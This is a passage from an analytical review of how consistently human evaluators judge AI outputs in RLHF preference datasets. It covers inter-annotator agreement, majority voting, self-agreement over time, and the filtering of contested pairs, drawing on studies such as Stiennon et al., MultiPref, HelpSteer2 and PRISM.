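These numbers come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 38% and 46% as the rates of agreement between researchers and labelers, but the appendix gives them as the rates between two labelers.

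After correction for chance, the researchers' 61% agreement on four options (0.48) is slightly higher than 73% agreement on two options (0.46).

The identity in the first section, which splits disagreement into a part within each source and a part between them, also applies to groups. If researchers and labelers had the same choice probabilities, a researcher and a labeler would agree at the average of the two within-group rates. That average is 50% for the happiest continuation and 53.5% for the best summary. The actual rates were 6 points and 15.5 points lower. With margins of 5 points, the first shortfall could be chance, but the second probably isn't. If both groups had wanted the same summaries and the labelers had only made more mistakes, spread evenly over the wrong options, the second shortfall would have been about 1 point, so the researchers being more careful would not explain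 it.

Ziegler and colleagues found a likely reason why their labelers disagreed with them. Their trained model copied whole sentences from the Reddit post 71% of the time, and labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones on 96% of posts. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate and copying is quick to check, so labelers could work fast by mainly looking for it, but the researchers wanted something else from a summary. Scale's quality control would have struggled to expose this difference, because it tested freelancers on items where several trusted labelers had already agreed and so could not catch a habit those labelers shared.

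Some of the labelers' preference for copied text may have been justified, though. In the later project, labelers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the dataset's reference summary, and Stiennon and colleagues generally agreed with these judgments when they checked them by hand.

That project also changed how the team worked with labelers. During training, labelers learned immediately after some comparisons which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and fired the lowest performers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (InstructGPT) used a similar approach for a much wider range of tasks. All the rates below are for choices between two outputs.

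| Task | Who chose | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Two labelers, training data | 72% |
| Reddit summaries | Labeler and researcher, training data | 73 ± 3% |
| Reddit summaries | Labeler and researcher, outputs of one small model | 77 ± 2% |
| Reddit summaries | Two researchers, outputs of the same small model | 73 ± 4% |
| Reddit summaries | Two researchers, hardest pairs | about 65% |
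| Reddit summaries | Two researchers, easiest pairs | about 80% |
| Reddit summaries | Researchers who had discussed the pairs | about 95% |
| Open-ended requests | Two training labelers | 72.6 ± 1.5% |
| Open-ended requests | Two labelers from outside the project | 77.3 ± 1.3% |

The margins for summaries are one standard error, so the 77% and the 73% for the small model's outputs are too imprecise to rank. The margins for open-ended requests are 95% confidence intervals, so the difference between the two groups of labelers is very unlikely to be due to chance.

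The outside labelers' higher agreement is surprising because they had not taken the screening test that the training labelers passed, so screening cannot have produced it. The test selected people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful outputs, and such people may notice more reasons to object to a reply. The two groups may also have judged pairs of different difficulty.

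The difficulty of a comparison has a large effect on agreement. In the hardest summary pairs, the same trained model wrote both summaries at a high temperature, a setting that makes its text more random. The easiest pairs matched a high-temperature summary from an earlier model with the summary written by the post's author. If a developer starts comparing a model's outputs mostly with each other instead of with human text, agreement can fall by 15 points even if evaluators are just as careful as before.

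### What a majority of three can show

If evaluators share one preference and make independent mistakes, a majority should be right more often than one person. In the part of Stiennon and colleagues' training data that several labelers had judged, a single labeler agreed with a researcher 72% of the time, and the majority of three labelers did so 77% of the time. The 77% in the table is a different measurement, for single labelers.

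Suppose that every pair has a summary that everyone would prefer on careful reflection, and that each judge picks it with probability a. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.72 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \frac{1+\sqrt{0.44}}{2} \approx 0.83$$

Each judge is then right about 83% of the time. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

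$$a^3 + 3a^2(1-a) \approx 0.92$$

The researcher is also wrong 17% of the time. A majority that is right 92% of the time therefore matches the researcher with probability 0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17, or about 78%, compared with the reported 77%. Even a panel of a thousand labelers would match a single researcher only 83% of the time, because the panel would be right but the researcher would still make mistakes.

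Suppose instead that 44% of the pairs are so clear that everyone agrees, while on the other 56% each person picks at random. Two judges agree on 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.5 = 72% of pairs, as before. But the majority of three random picks is also random, so the majority would match the researcher 72% of the time and the two extra labels would add nothing.

Real pairs probably lie between these extremes. If a share p of judges would pick the first summary, let s = 2p − 1, which is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 for a unanimous choice. Two judges agree with probability (1 + s²)/2, and a majority of three matches another judge with probability

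$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{3s^2 - s^4}{4}$$

If two evaluators agree on 72% of pairs, the average of s² is 0.44, where s is the difference between the shares of evaluators who prefer each option in a pair. The majority of three evaluators then agrees with a fourth at a rate of 0.83 minus a quarter of the average of s⁴. The average of s⁴ is larger when the pairs differ more in difficulty, so a majority helps less.

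| How the pairs divide the judges | Two judges agree | Majority of three matches a researcher | Best possible match with single labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 to 17 on every pair | 72% | 78% | 83% |
| 90 to 10 on half, 74 to 26 on the other half | 72% | 77% | 82% |
| Unanimous on 44%, even split on 56% | 72% | 72% | 72% |

The last column shows the accuracy of a perfect reward model, one that always picks the summary most judges prefer. A model with 70% accuracy against single labels could be 2 or 13 points below that accuracy, depending on how difficulty varies.

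The reported gain is evidence against the third row, in which every disputed pair is a coin toss. The evidence is modest because Stiennon and colleagues gave no margin of error for the 77% and had enough shared comparisons on only a subset of the data. It also can't distinguish between the first two rows, which differ by one point.

Some pairs are harder to judge than others. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives two examples from the dataset that Stiennon and colleagues released, each with 22 votes. In the first, both summaries of a post about a road trip ask nearly the same question: whether the writer should revisit childhood places or see new ones. The votes split 11 to 11. In the second, one summary of a post about dating a married man is confusing and the other is clear, and all 22 votes went to the clear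 one. If every pair split judges 83% to 17%, about one in 3,500 pairs with 22 votes would split 11 to 11. If judges chose at random, 17% of such pairs would. Gooding and Mansoor picked these examples to illustrate the extremes, but the first would be hard to find if all pairs were equally difficult.

A more serious limit is that the calculation uses only the share of judges who pick each summary, not why they pick it. Suppose that on every pair 83% of people firmly prefer one summary, 17% just as firmly prefer the other, and nobody makes mistakes. Two people chosen at random still agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three still matches a fourth person 78% of the time. The gain from majority voting is therefore as consistent with a stable minority taste as with random error. Repeat answers from the same people would distinguish the two. More votes also would not have corrected the 2019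 labelers' shared taste for copying.

### Whether discussion recovers a preference or creates one

Researchers who had discussed the pairs with each other agreed 95% of the time, by far the highest rate in the early data. If discussion raises agreement by removing errors, it would have to remove nearly all of them. On the hardest pairs, 65% agreement implies that each researcher errs about 23% of the time, while 95% agreement implies an error rate below 3%.

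For some pairs, discussion plausibly recovers a preference that both researchers already had. One summary may contain an invented detail that a tired reader missed. Once a colleague points it out, the two agree, because both would have chosen the other summary if they had noticed the detail.

Other pairs have no such detail. Ziegler and colleagues, who found comparing summaries hard themselves, explain that a labeler may see clearly which summary is accurate and which covers the important points, but each usually has some deficiency, so choosing means trading one quality off against another. When two people settle such a trade-off by talking, the discussion may create the preference, because their agreement may depend on who speaks first or argues better, or on a rule they invent on the spot, such as "coverage wins unless the summary is misleading".

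The 95% figure isn't enough to tell which of these accounts is right. Stiennon and colleagues did not report alongside it how many pairs the researchers had discussed, what they had chosen beforehand, or whether they gave the same answers later when alone. Some agreement after a conversation is also almost automatic, because people who have just reached a conclusion together will usually both report it.

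*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) provides a better test of discussion, though its task was to identify which human values, such as justice or wisdom and knowledge, appear in RLHF datasets. Five researchers discussed the categories at length and practiced on examples, then independently labeled the same 200 texts, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85. Because they labeled independently after the discussion, this agreement shows that they had learned a shared rule. It does not show that they would have agreed without the discussion, and deciding which value a text expresses may be easier than deciding which of two texts is better.

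The summarization project built shared rules in a similar way. The researchers first judged many pairs themselves, discussed their disagreements with a few hired labelers, and then wrote the instructions for everyone else. Labelers later discussed difficult comparisons in the chat room. Some of the 72% agreement between labelers may therefore reflect discussion too, and their errors may not be independent, though the majority calculation requires them to be. Even after discussion, researchers who had agreed on written instructions disagreed on about a quarter of pairs when they judged alone.

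Developers can avoid forcing the trade-off. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary instead of ranking it against others. Two people might disagree about which problem matters most and still accept that both are real. This would raise agreement without requiring either to adopt the other's priorities, but a developer would then have to decide how to weigh the problems.

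### Evidence that evaluators really differ

Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed about the preferred response in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They left out pairs on which every annotator was indifferent or had only a slight preference. They attributed most disagreement to individual taste. Each MultiPref pair has four annotators, who compared the two responses directly. Each HelpSteer2 pair has three to five, who scored each response separately from 1 to 5, so the preference is the difference between the two scores.

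They also calculated Cohen's kappa with quadratic weights, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale. "A much better" against "A slightly better" gets a penalty of 1, and "A much better" against "B much better" gets a penalty of 16. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, which means the average penalty was 73% of what chance would produce in MultiPref and 61% in HelpSteer2.

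These values are low, but they don't establish that people have different tastes. Four annotators with the same preferences who each err independently 12% of the time will fail to be unanimous on 40% of pairs, about the share of contested pairs in MultiPref. Splits also become more common as annotators are added. With a 17% error rate, three annotators split on about 42% of pairs, four on 52% and five on 60%. A dataset with more votes per pair will therefore look more contested even if its annotators are just as good.

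On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator strongly preferred the first response and at least one strongly preferred the second. These disagreements are harder to explain as slips by nearly indifferent annotators, who would more often report a slight preference. Annotators who disagree this strongly probably used different criteria, or one of them missed a serious error.

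Zhang and colleagues read pairs that annotators disagreed on, and the causes they identified support the same conclusion. A disagreement can have several causes, so the percentages in each column add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
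| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Choice between two refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Safety of the response | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, although developers usually treat it as a bias that all evaluators share. If everyone just favored longer replies, a difference in length would produce agreement. Refusals and safety cause much of the disagreement in MultiPref but almost none in HelpSteer2, presumably because the requests differ. So both the causes and the frequency of disagreement depend partly on what developers ask people to judge.

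Error could explain some of the disagreement, as the last row shows. In about a quarter of the contested HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one response contained a mistake, which one annotator may have overlooked. MultiPref's 189 annotators judged about 225 pairs each, so its data could be used to test whether people who pick the shorter reply on one request tend to do so on others, but Zhang and colleagues classified only the pairs.

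*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared highly educated annotators who had been through several rounds of training with people hired from the general public. Both groups judged 209 pairs of responses to requests on topics including general knowledge, logic and mathematics, and either chose the better response or called the two equal. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group chose a winner and the other called the responses equal. When the team left out ties, 77% of verdicts matched and 6.5% were opposite. Those figures don't add up to 100%, so the team evidently kept some pairs that one group had called equal.

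This resembles Jha's result for MultiPref, where crowdworkers and experts who were unanimous within their own group picked opposite winners on 9.2% of pairs. In both comparisons, training seems to change whether people see a difference much more often than it reverses their preference. Labelers and researchers in the 2019 study disagreed more, because they had different ideas of what made a summary good.

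Two older projects found larger gaps, according to Gooding and Mansoor. SummEval is a collection of model-written summaries of news articles, scored by experts and crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' scores did not correlate with the experts', so Gooding and Mansoor used only the experts'. In a 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic's researchers found that they and crowdworkers agreed poorly on average. They also concluded that a crowdworker's agreement with researchers did not reliably predict the overall quality of that person's conversations with the model. If so, dropping people who disagree with the researchers could remove some of the best contributors.

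Yan and colleagues also show how easily the choice of pairs can distort a comparison. They had the AI system GPT-4 judge 85 pairs, and it agreed with the trained annotators on 64% of them and with the public group on 44%. In the main text, they present the 64% as lower than the 70% agreement between the two human groups. But they chose the 85 pairs mainly from cases where those two groups had disagreed, so GPT-4 had a harder set.

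### What happens when developers remove contested pairs

Stiennon and colleagues found that dropping low-confidence labels made their reward model worse, and that leaving out workers with poor agreement rates did not help. If disagreement were mostly error, both changes should have improved the model. They did filter the validation labels they used to choose between reward models. For each labeler, they found the confidence level above which that person should match the researchers 80% of the time, and kept only the labels above it. Accuracy on these labels measures how well a model predicts firm preferences, and is likely to be higher than its accuracy on all pairs.

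Gooding and Mansoor tested the effect of agreement more directly. They made four training sets of 2,000 pairs each from comparisons that more than one person had judged. One set had the pairs with the highest agreement, one had those with the lowest, one matched the full data's spread of agreement, and one was a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other pairs.

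The model trained on low-agreement pairs learned slowest and did worst, as one would expect if many of its labels were nearly random. The model trained on a mix of agreement levels did best, ahead of the one trained on high-agreement pairs. The researchers suggest that a mix lets a model learn from both easy and difficult examples, while clear-cut pairs may teach it only superficial signs of quality.

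This result is weak evidence about whether the disagreements came from taste. The Bradley-Terry model also predicts it, because close pairs show that the gap between two rewards is small, and a model trained only on lopsided pairs never learns that. The test set was a random sample, which favored the model trained on a similar mix. The random training set also closely resembled the one with a spread of agreement levels, so the two were hardly separate experiments.

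Agreement also affected which qualities the models learned. Gooding and Mansoor compared the reward scores with the SummEval experts' judgments using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| High agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
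| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The spread produced the best scores for coherence and relevance but did much worse than high-agreement pairs on factual consistency. This is probably because evaluators agree when a summary gets a fact wrong and disagree about which points to include. If so, a developer who keeps only unanimous pairs would train a model that avoids factual errors well but has learned less about what to include.

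Majority voting is a milder filter, since it removes dissenting labels but keeps the pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on either majority labels or all labels, then tested them against every individual label. The models trained on majority labels picked the response that annotators preferred 66.3% of the time on MultiPref and 68.3% on HelpSteer2, compared with 64.8% and 67.8% for those trained on all labels. Majority voting therefore did not reduce accuracy by this measure. The models that predict a spread of rewards, which can also flag contested pairs, were about as accurate.

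Zhang and colleagues recommend removing contested pairs from evaluations. They found that an AI judge named a winner about as often on contested MultiPref pairs (74%) as on pairs where people agreed (73%), so a model could lose points for a choice that many people would have preferred. They also used their reward models to find the requests in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, that were most likely to divide people. In 21 of the top 50, one response complied and another refused, and the benchmark's AI judge favored the complying response every time. Removing such requests makes a benchmark fairer to models that refuse or ask for clarification, but the benchmark no longer measures how models handle the requests that people disagree about most.

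Filtering also changes what later researchers can learn about disagreement. The published version of HelpSteer2 excludes pairs with high disagreement and has about 10,000 pairs, while the full set that Zhang and colleagues analyzed has about 12,000. If all of the roughly 2,000 excluded pairs were contested, removing them would lower the contested share from 24% to about 9%. Jha's filter for MultiPref was stricter. It kept 28% of pairs, and preferences are likely to look most stable on those.

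## How often the same evaluator repeats a judgment

Ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons between two chatbot replies after three days, and they picked the same reply as before about two-thirds of the time. The sample is small, but this is one of the few direct measurements of how stable evaluators' preferences between AI outputs are.

For decades, researchers who evaluate language technology have had evaluators judge some items more than once. Lin and Hovy (2002), in *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Summaries*, found that assessors in DUC 2001, a US government evaluation of automatic summarizers, sometimes gave different scores to the same summary. In the annual WMT campaigns, annotators ranked competing machine translations, judging some of them twice, and generally agreed with their own earlier judgments more often than with other annotators. Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy (2023),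 in *Consistency is Key*, reviewed research on language processing and found that it rarely reports self-agreement.

### Preferences between chatbot replies after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested whether people like replies that draw on what a chatbot remembers about them. Participants supplied a personal profile, recent events and queries from their own ChatGPT history. For each query, the same model wrote one reply with access to these memories and one without. Participants compared the two replies side by side on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. They were told to judge only by which reply they would rather receive.

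These conditions favor stable answers. The participants had asked the questions themselves, so they didn't have to guess what a stranger wanted. An AI system had also screened 100 candidate pairs per person, and the team kept the 15 in which the memories had made the biggest difference. Evaluators in an ordinary RLHF project often compare replies that are much more alike.

Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 pairs again.

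| First judgment | Same reply preferred after three days | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–74% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–77% |

The intervals are calculated from the counts and treat the 75 comparisons as independent. The true uncertainty is larger because each of the ten people judged several pairs, so one unusual person could shift the total. If two of them had guessed and everyone had judged a similar number of pairs, the other eight would have repeated 72.5% of their choices.

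An evaluator with a choice probability p of 0.8 would produce a rate of 68% if they had forgotten their first answer and had not changed their mind. A single repeat after three days can't show whether anyone did change their mind, because without same-day repeats, all 32 points of disagreement could be noise. Suppose the same people had repeated 74% of their choices within one sitting. By the disagreement identity, the 6-point drop from 74% to 68% would be the average squared change in p, so p would typically have moved by about 24 percentage points in three days.

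#### What counts as a change

A participant who first preferred reply A and later answered "about the same" counts as having changed their judgment, because the same reply had to win both times. The published results do not separate these cases from full reversals, so the rate of full reversals could be anywhere from 0% to 32%.

The main data allow a rough estimate of how often participants reversed their preference. They answered "about the same" in 148 of 821 judgments, or 18%. If they did so equally often in the second session, 13 or 14 of the 24 changes were moves to a tie and 10 or 11 were reversals, a flip rate of about 14%. Excluding ties, participants would have picked the same reply about 83% of the time. The real flip rate is probably higher than 14%, because people who had a preference three days earlier are less likely than average to answer "about the same".

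Ties also lower the rate expected from guessing. An evaluator with no preferences who answered "about the same" 18% of the time would pick the original reply again on 41% of pairs, so the 68% is further above chance than it would be if chance were 50%.

None of the 75 repeated pairs was a tie in the first session. About 13 would have been ties if the team had chosen pairs at random, so they evidently repeated only pairs on which the participant had picked a winner. The results therefore can't show whether people who saw no difference on the first day would still see none on the fourth. This matters because most developers who force evaluators to choose turn judgments of no difference into preferences.

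### Strong and slight preferences

Participants repeated strong preferences 15 percentage points more often than slight ones. A difference in this direction is plausible, because when most of an evaluator's considerations favor one reply, they should both feel more strongly and be more likely to choose it again. The rates correspond to choice probabilities of 0.85 for strong preferences and 0.71 for slight ones. But the samples are so small that a gap of this size would appear about one time in six even if strength made no difference.

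The team nevertheless relied on this gap when they built their reward model, which predicts the reply a person will prefer. They kept 291 strong preferences and discarded the slight ones, which made up 57% of the 673 judgments with a winner. They based this decision on 29 repeated judgments, 17 of which had stayed the same. But Stiennon and colleagues' experience with low-confidence labels suggests that a label from someone who would pick the same reply 71% of the time still carries information about what they like.

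Strong preferences made up 61% of the repeated pairs but only 43% of the main data. If the repeated pairs had contained the same mix of strong and weaker preferences as the main data, evaluators would have repeated their judgments about 65% of the time instead of 68%.

The reward model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences correctly, which the team describes as approaching the 73.9% rate at which people repeated such preferences. The model may still have room to improve, because self-agreement, like agreement between two labelers, is not an upper limit on accuracy.

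A perfect model would be right on between 74% and 85% of these pairs, depending on how much the pairs vary in difficulty. A model with 72.8% accuracy may therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 12 points below a perfect model, and further below if many of the recorded changes were ties.

### Similar items in PRISM

PRISM is much larger, and some of its participants rated the same text more than once. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They rated each response by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The interface recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number to avoid anchoring participants to their earlier scores. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a slider adds some noise within each person's ratings.

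Ghafouri and colleagues searched this dataset for cases in which one person had rated nearly the same item twice. They kept pairs of ratings whose prompts scored at least 0.90 on an automated similarity measure, where 1 means identical. They called a pair inconsistent if its two ratings differed by 15 points or more. Of 683 pairs, 136 (20%) were inconsistent.

This 20% is not a rate of self-disagreement, because many of the pairs involve different responses. The team later narrowed the 136 pairs to find exact repeats:

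| Requirement added | Inconsistent pairs left |
|---|---|
| Same person, similar prompts, scores at least 15 points apart | 136 |
| Identical prompts | 135 |
| Identical responses | 65 |
| Same model | 44 |

More than half of the pairs drop out once the responses have to match. Some of those responses may have differed only slightly, but it is not inconsistent to give different scores to two different answers to the same question. PRISM's interface asks people to score different answers to the same question, since up to four models respond to each opening prompt.

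The 15-point cutoff can also count noise as inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues chose it because it is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores, and they regard anything larger as more than ordinary noise. But if the shifts follow a bell curve around zero, about 32% of them will exceed one standard deviation. An evaluator with stable preferences who places the slider imprecisely would then look inconsistent on about a third of repeats.

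Other figures in the paper do not fit the 20% inconsistency rate. The average difference across all 683 pairs is 23.7 points. If 547 of the pairs differ by less than 15 points, the other 136 must differ by an average of more than 60, but the 44 exact repeats among them differ by an average of only 35. A robustness check with the same 0.90 threshold found 43,933 similar pairs, evidently from a wider pool, and 55% of them were inconsistent. That rate hardly changed at thresholds from 0.60 to 1.00, as one would expect if most of those pairs were two responses to the same prompt, because such pairs would meet any of these thresholds. The typical annotator's inconsistency rate of 56%, which the paper reports next to the 20%, is close to the rate in this wider pool.

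A change in an evaluator's score doesn't always flip their preference. One participant scored a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. Their preference would have flipped if a competing response had scored 60 both times, but not if it had scored 40 both times.

### What the 44 exact repeats can show

In the 44 exact repeats, the same person scored the same model's response to the same prompt more than once, and the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. Ghafouri and colleagues selected these repeats because the scores differed, so the rate of large changes can't be calculated from them. It would be 73% if there were 60 exact repeats in total and 7% if there were 600.

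It is also unclear whether each person rated the item on two separate occasions. After the opening turn, only the highest-rated model continues the conversation, and participants rate two of its responses at each turn. The responses are sampled randomly, and Kirk and colleagues had instructed the models to use 50 words or fewer, so two responses to a simple message could easily be identical. The selection steps did not require the two ratings to come from different turns or conversations, so some of the 44 repeats may be identical responses that a participant saw at the same time. At least three of the published examples come from the middle of a conversation, including a message that thanks the model for its advice and one that begins "I disagree".

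Someone who gives identical texts on the same screen scores of 90 and 59 has probably misunderstood the task or overlooked that the texts are identical, whereas someone who gives them those scores an hour apart may have changed their mind. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues describe also include a score of exactly 50. If the slider starts in the middle, some participants may not have moved it.

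In the strongest example, one participant rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Participants never saw more than two responses from the same model at once, so these scores must come from at least two turns rather than a single screen of identical texts. It is hard to think of a preference that would explain this range. But the participant may have scored the greeting relative to the responses beside it, and a plain greeting can look poor next to a friendlier one.

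#### Testing the classification

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases into their four types of response. They first coded each case on five features: the type of content, the quality of the response, the pattern of the scores, whether several criteria applied and could conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about such content. They then used these codes to guide the final label.

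| Type of content | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artifact | Genuine preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ethical or political topics | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Requests to produce something | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 44 | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

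The researchers treat the strong link between content and label as evidence that the types are meaningful. A simple test is to label every inconsistency about greetings or facts a non-attitude and every other one a constructed preference. This rule reproduces 38 of the 44 labels without using the participants' scores.

The two main types differ little in their scores. Scores labeled non-attitudes differ by an average of 36.5 points, and those labeled constructed preferences by 33.1. The gap would probably be larger if people were answering at random in one group and weighing real considerations in the other. Non-attitudes should produce scores scattered across the slider, while constructed preferences should produce a few recurring scores, one for each way of looking at the response.

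The labels also depart from the taxonomy, in which changing answers to an identical item indicates a non-attitude. All 44 cases involve identical items, yet the researchers labeled 14 of them constructed preferences because they inferred from the content that participants could have judged the response in more than one legitimate way. The Kanye answer, for example, could seem either balanced or evasive. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody asked the participants why they had given different scores.

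The evidence for measurement artifacts is stronger, because the response had clearly failed. In one case, the model repeated the user's question word for word, and a participant scored this response 47 once and 1 the other time. The response is not middling by any sensible criterion, so inattention explains the difference better than taste does.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are interpretations and that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently. Their cases show that some people give very different scores to the same text. The split of 57% non-attitudes and 32% constructed preferences is weak evidence of how common either is among evaluators, even within PRISM.

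Researchers could get a better answer from PRISM's public data by taking every exact repeat from separate conversations, including those with matching scores, and reporting the whole distribution of score differences. If non-attitudes are common, a person's scores for the same greeting should differ about as much as their scores for unrelated greetings. If most participants score the same greeting within a few points, the "Hello" case is an outlier.

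### Evaluators who agree with themselves but not each other

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* measured how well annotators agreed with each other and with their own earlier judgments about how similar two AI responses were. Eight annotators rated pairs of responses from 1 ("very different") to 5 ("nearly identical"). They rated overall similarity first and, a day later, rated similarity of meaning and of form separately. Three annotators judged each of the 90 main pairs. In each round, each annotator also saw three of their own pairs a second time, at least 12 items after the original.

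| Rating | Same person repeats the exact rating | Same person within one point | Two people within one point | Krippendorff's alpha between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 78% | 0.37 |
| Similarity of meaning | 19 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 82% | 0.33 |
| Similarity of form | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 84% | 0.61 |

Different annotators' ratings were usually within one point of each other, but this is weak evidence of agreement because two people picking 2, 3 or 4 at random would also be within one point 78% of the time. The low alphas for overall similarity and meaning show that the annotators agreed little beyond chance.

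If the annotators had been picking 2, 3 or 4 at random, all 24 repeats would have fallen within one point of the original rating only about once in 400 tries, so chance is unlikely to explain their consistency. With so few repeats, the true rate of changes of more than one point could be as high as 12%, but that is still below the 22% of comparisons in which two people's overall ratings were at least two points apart.

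The disagreement identity has a version for ratings, which gives the size of the gap between people. For a given pair of responses, the average squared difference between two people's ratings equals the average squared difference between each person's own repeats, plus the squared gap between the two people's mean ratings:

$$E[(X-Y)^2] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(E[(X-X')^2] + E[(Y-Y')^2]\big) + (\mu_X-\mu_Y)^2$$

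Here X and X′ are one person's two ratings, Y and Y′ are the other's, and μ is each person's mean rating.

When annotators repeated their overall similarity ratings, they changed 8 of 24 by one point each, so the squared difference between an annotator's own ratings averaged 0.33. Two different annotators were at least two points apart (a squared difference of at least 4) in 22% of comparisons, so the squared difference between annotators averaged at least 0.88, which is at least 0.54 higher. Two annotators' mean ratings of the same pair were therefore typically at least 0.7 points apart, and more repeats would not remove that gap.

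Annotators may have recognized pairs from earlier in the session, which could inflate this result. But to explain the whole excess, memory would have to have prevented about three in five of the changes they would otherwise have made. The pattern therefore suggests stable differences between people rather than random error around a shared view.

Those differences could come from how annotators use the scale rather than from taste. One annotator may rate a pair 4 while another, who sees the same similarities, rates it 3. If they do this consistently, it would produce the same excess. Pairwise comparisons largely avoid the problem, because evaluators only have to say which output is better. Similarity may also be easier to judge consistently than quality, because annotators rating similarity don't have to decide whether accuracy matters more than tone.

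### Why self-agreement and agreement between people need the same items

People in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* agreed with their own earlier choices 68% of the time, while OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other on about 73% of pairs. These figures come from different people judging different pairs, so they don't show that evaluators agree more with others than with themselves. Saravanan and colleagues show that when the same evaluators judge the same pairs, they agree with themselves at least as often as with each other on average, as long as their choice probabilities stay fixed and their repeated judgments are independent.

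The two figures also differ because the pairs were different, the chatbot study counted later ties as changes, and some participants may have changed their minds over three days.

None of the preference datasets covered so far measures, on the same items, both how often evaluators agree with themselves and how often they agree with each other. In the chatbot study, people judged replies to their own queries, so nobody else judged the same pairs. PRISM has the same limitation, and MultiPref has no repeat judgments by the same annotator. WMT's translation rankings come closest, because annotators ranked competing outputs and the campaigns tracked both kinds of agreement, but translation quality is a narrower question than which chatbot reply someone would rather receive.

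Adding repeats to an existing design would take little extra annotation. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and, where possible, in a different session. If MultiPref's 189 annotators had each repeated 5% of their roughly 225 pairs, the project would have collected about 2,100 repeats. That is enough to estimate average self-agreement to within about 2 percentage points if the rate is near 70%, and to compare it with agreement between people on the same pairs.

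About 11 repeats per annotator would not be enough to judge individuals, because the margin of error would be about 27 percentage points either way. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest 15–20 repeats for a reliable estimate of one person's consistency, but even 20 would leave a margin of about 20 points. A developer who dropped everyone below 60% consistency based on so few repeats would lose many careful evaluators who had been unlucky with a few close pairs.

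## How wording, response format and context change judgments

Researchers can also test how stable preferences are by asking about the same thing in different ways. In one such test, about one in six people changed their rating of how harmful a request was by more than 30 points out of 100 when they saw it reworded.

Judgments can change because a question is vague. An evaluator who judges a reply to "Is coffee good for you?" has to imagine who is asking, and may picture a healthy person one day and someone with high blood pressure the next. Their judgment for each person could be perfectly stable, and telling them who is asking would remove the variation. Alternatively, the evaluator may construct a preference from whatever the wording or the screen brings to mind, and a clearer question would only lead them to construct a different one. Ordinary noise can produce changes that look like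 either of these, so researchers also need to know how often answers change when the question stays the same. Few studies of wording or format have measured that.

### Rewording a request

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had the same 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. Their examples of the two extremes were a question about the weather in Seattle and a request for help with child trafficking. To get borderline cases, they had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 starting requests, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. They then used a program to select the final set, aiming to take 84% of it from the five middle levels.

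No one rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used an automated similarity score to find seven pairs of requests with similar meanings. One researcher judged three pairs equivalent and decided which request was more harmful in each of the other four.

| Equivalent pair | Average rating of each version | Ratings within 15 points | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
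| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 89% | 5% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find security flaws | 48.2 and 49.3 | 63% | 22% |
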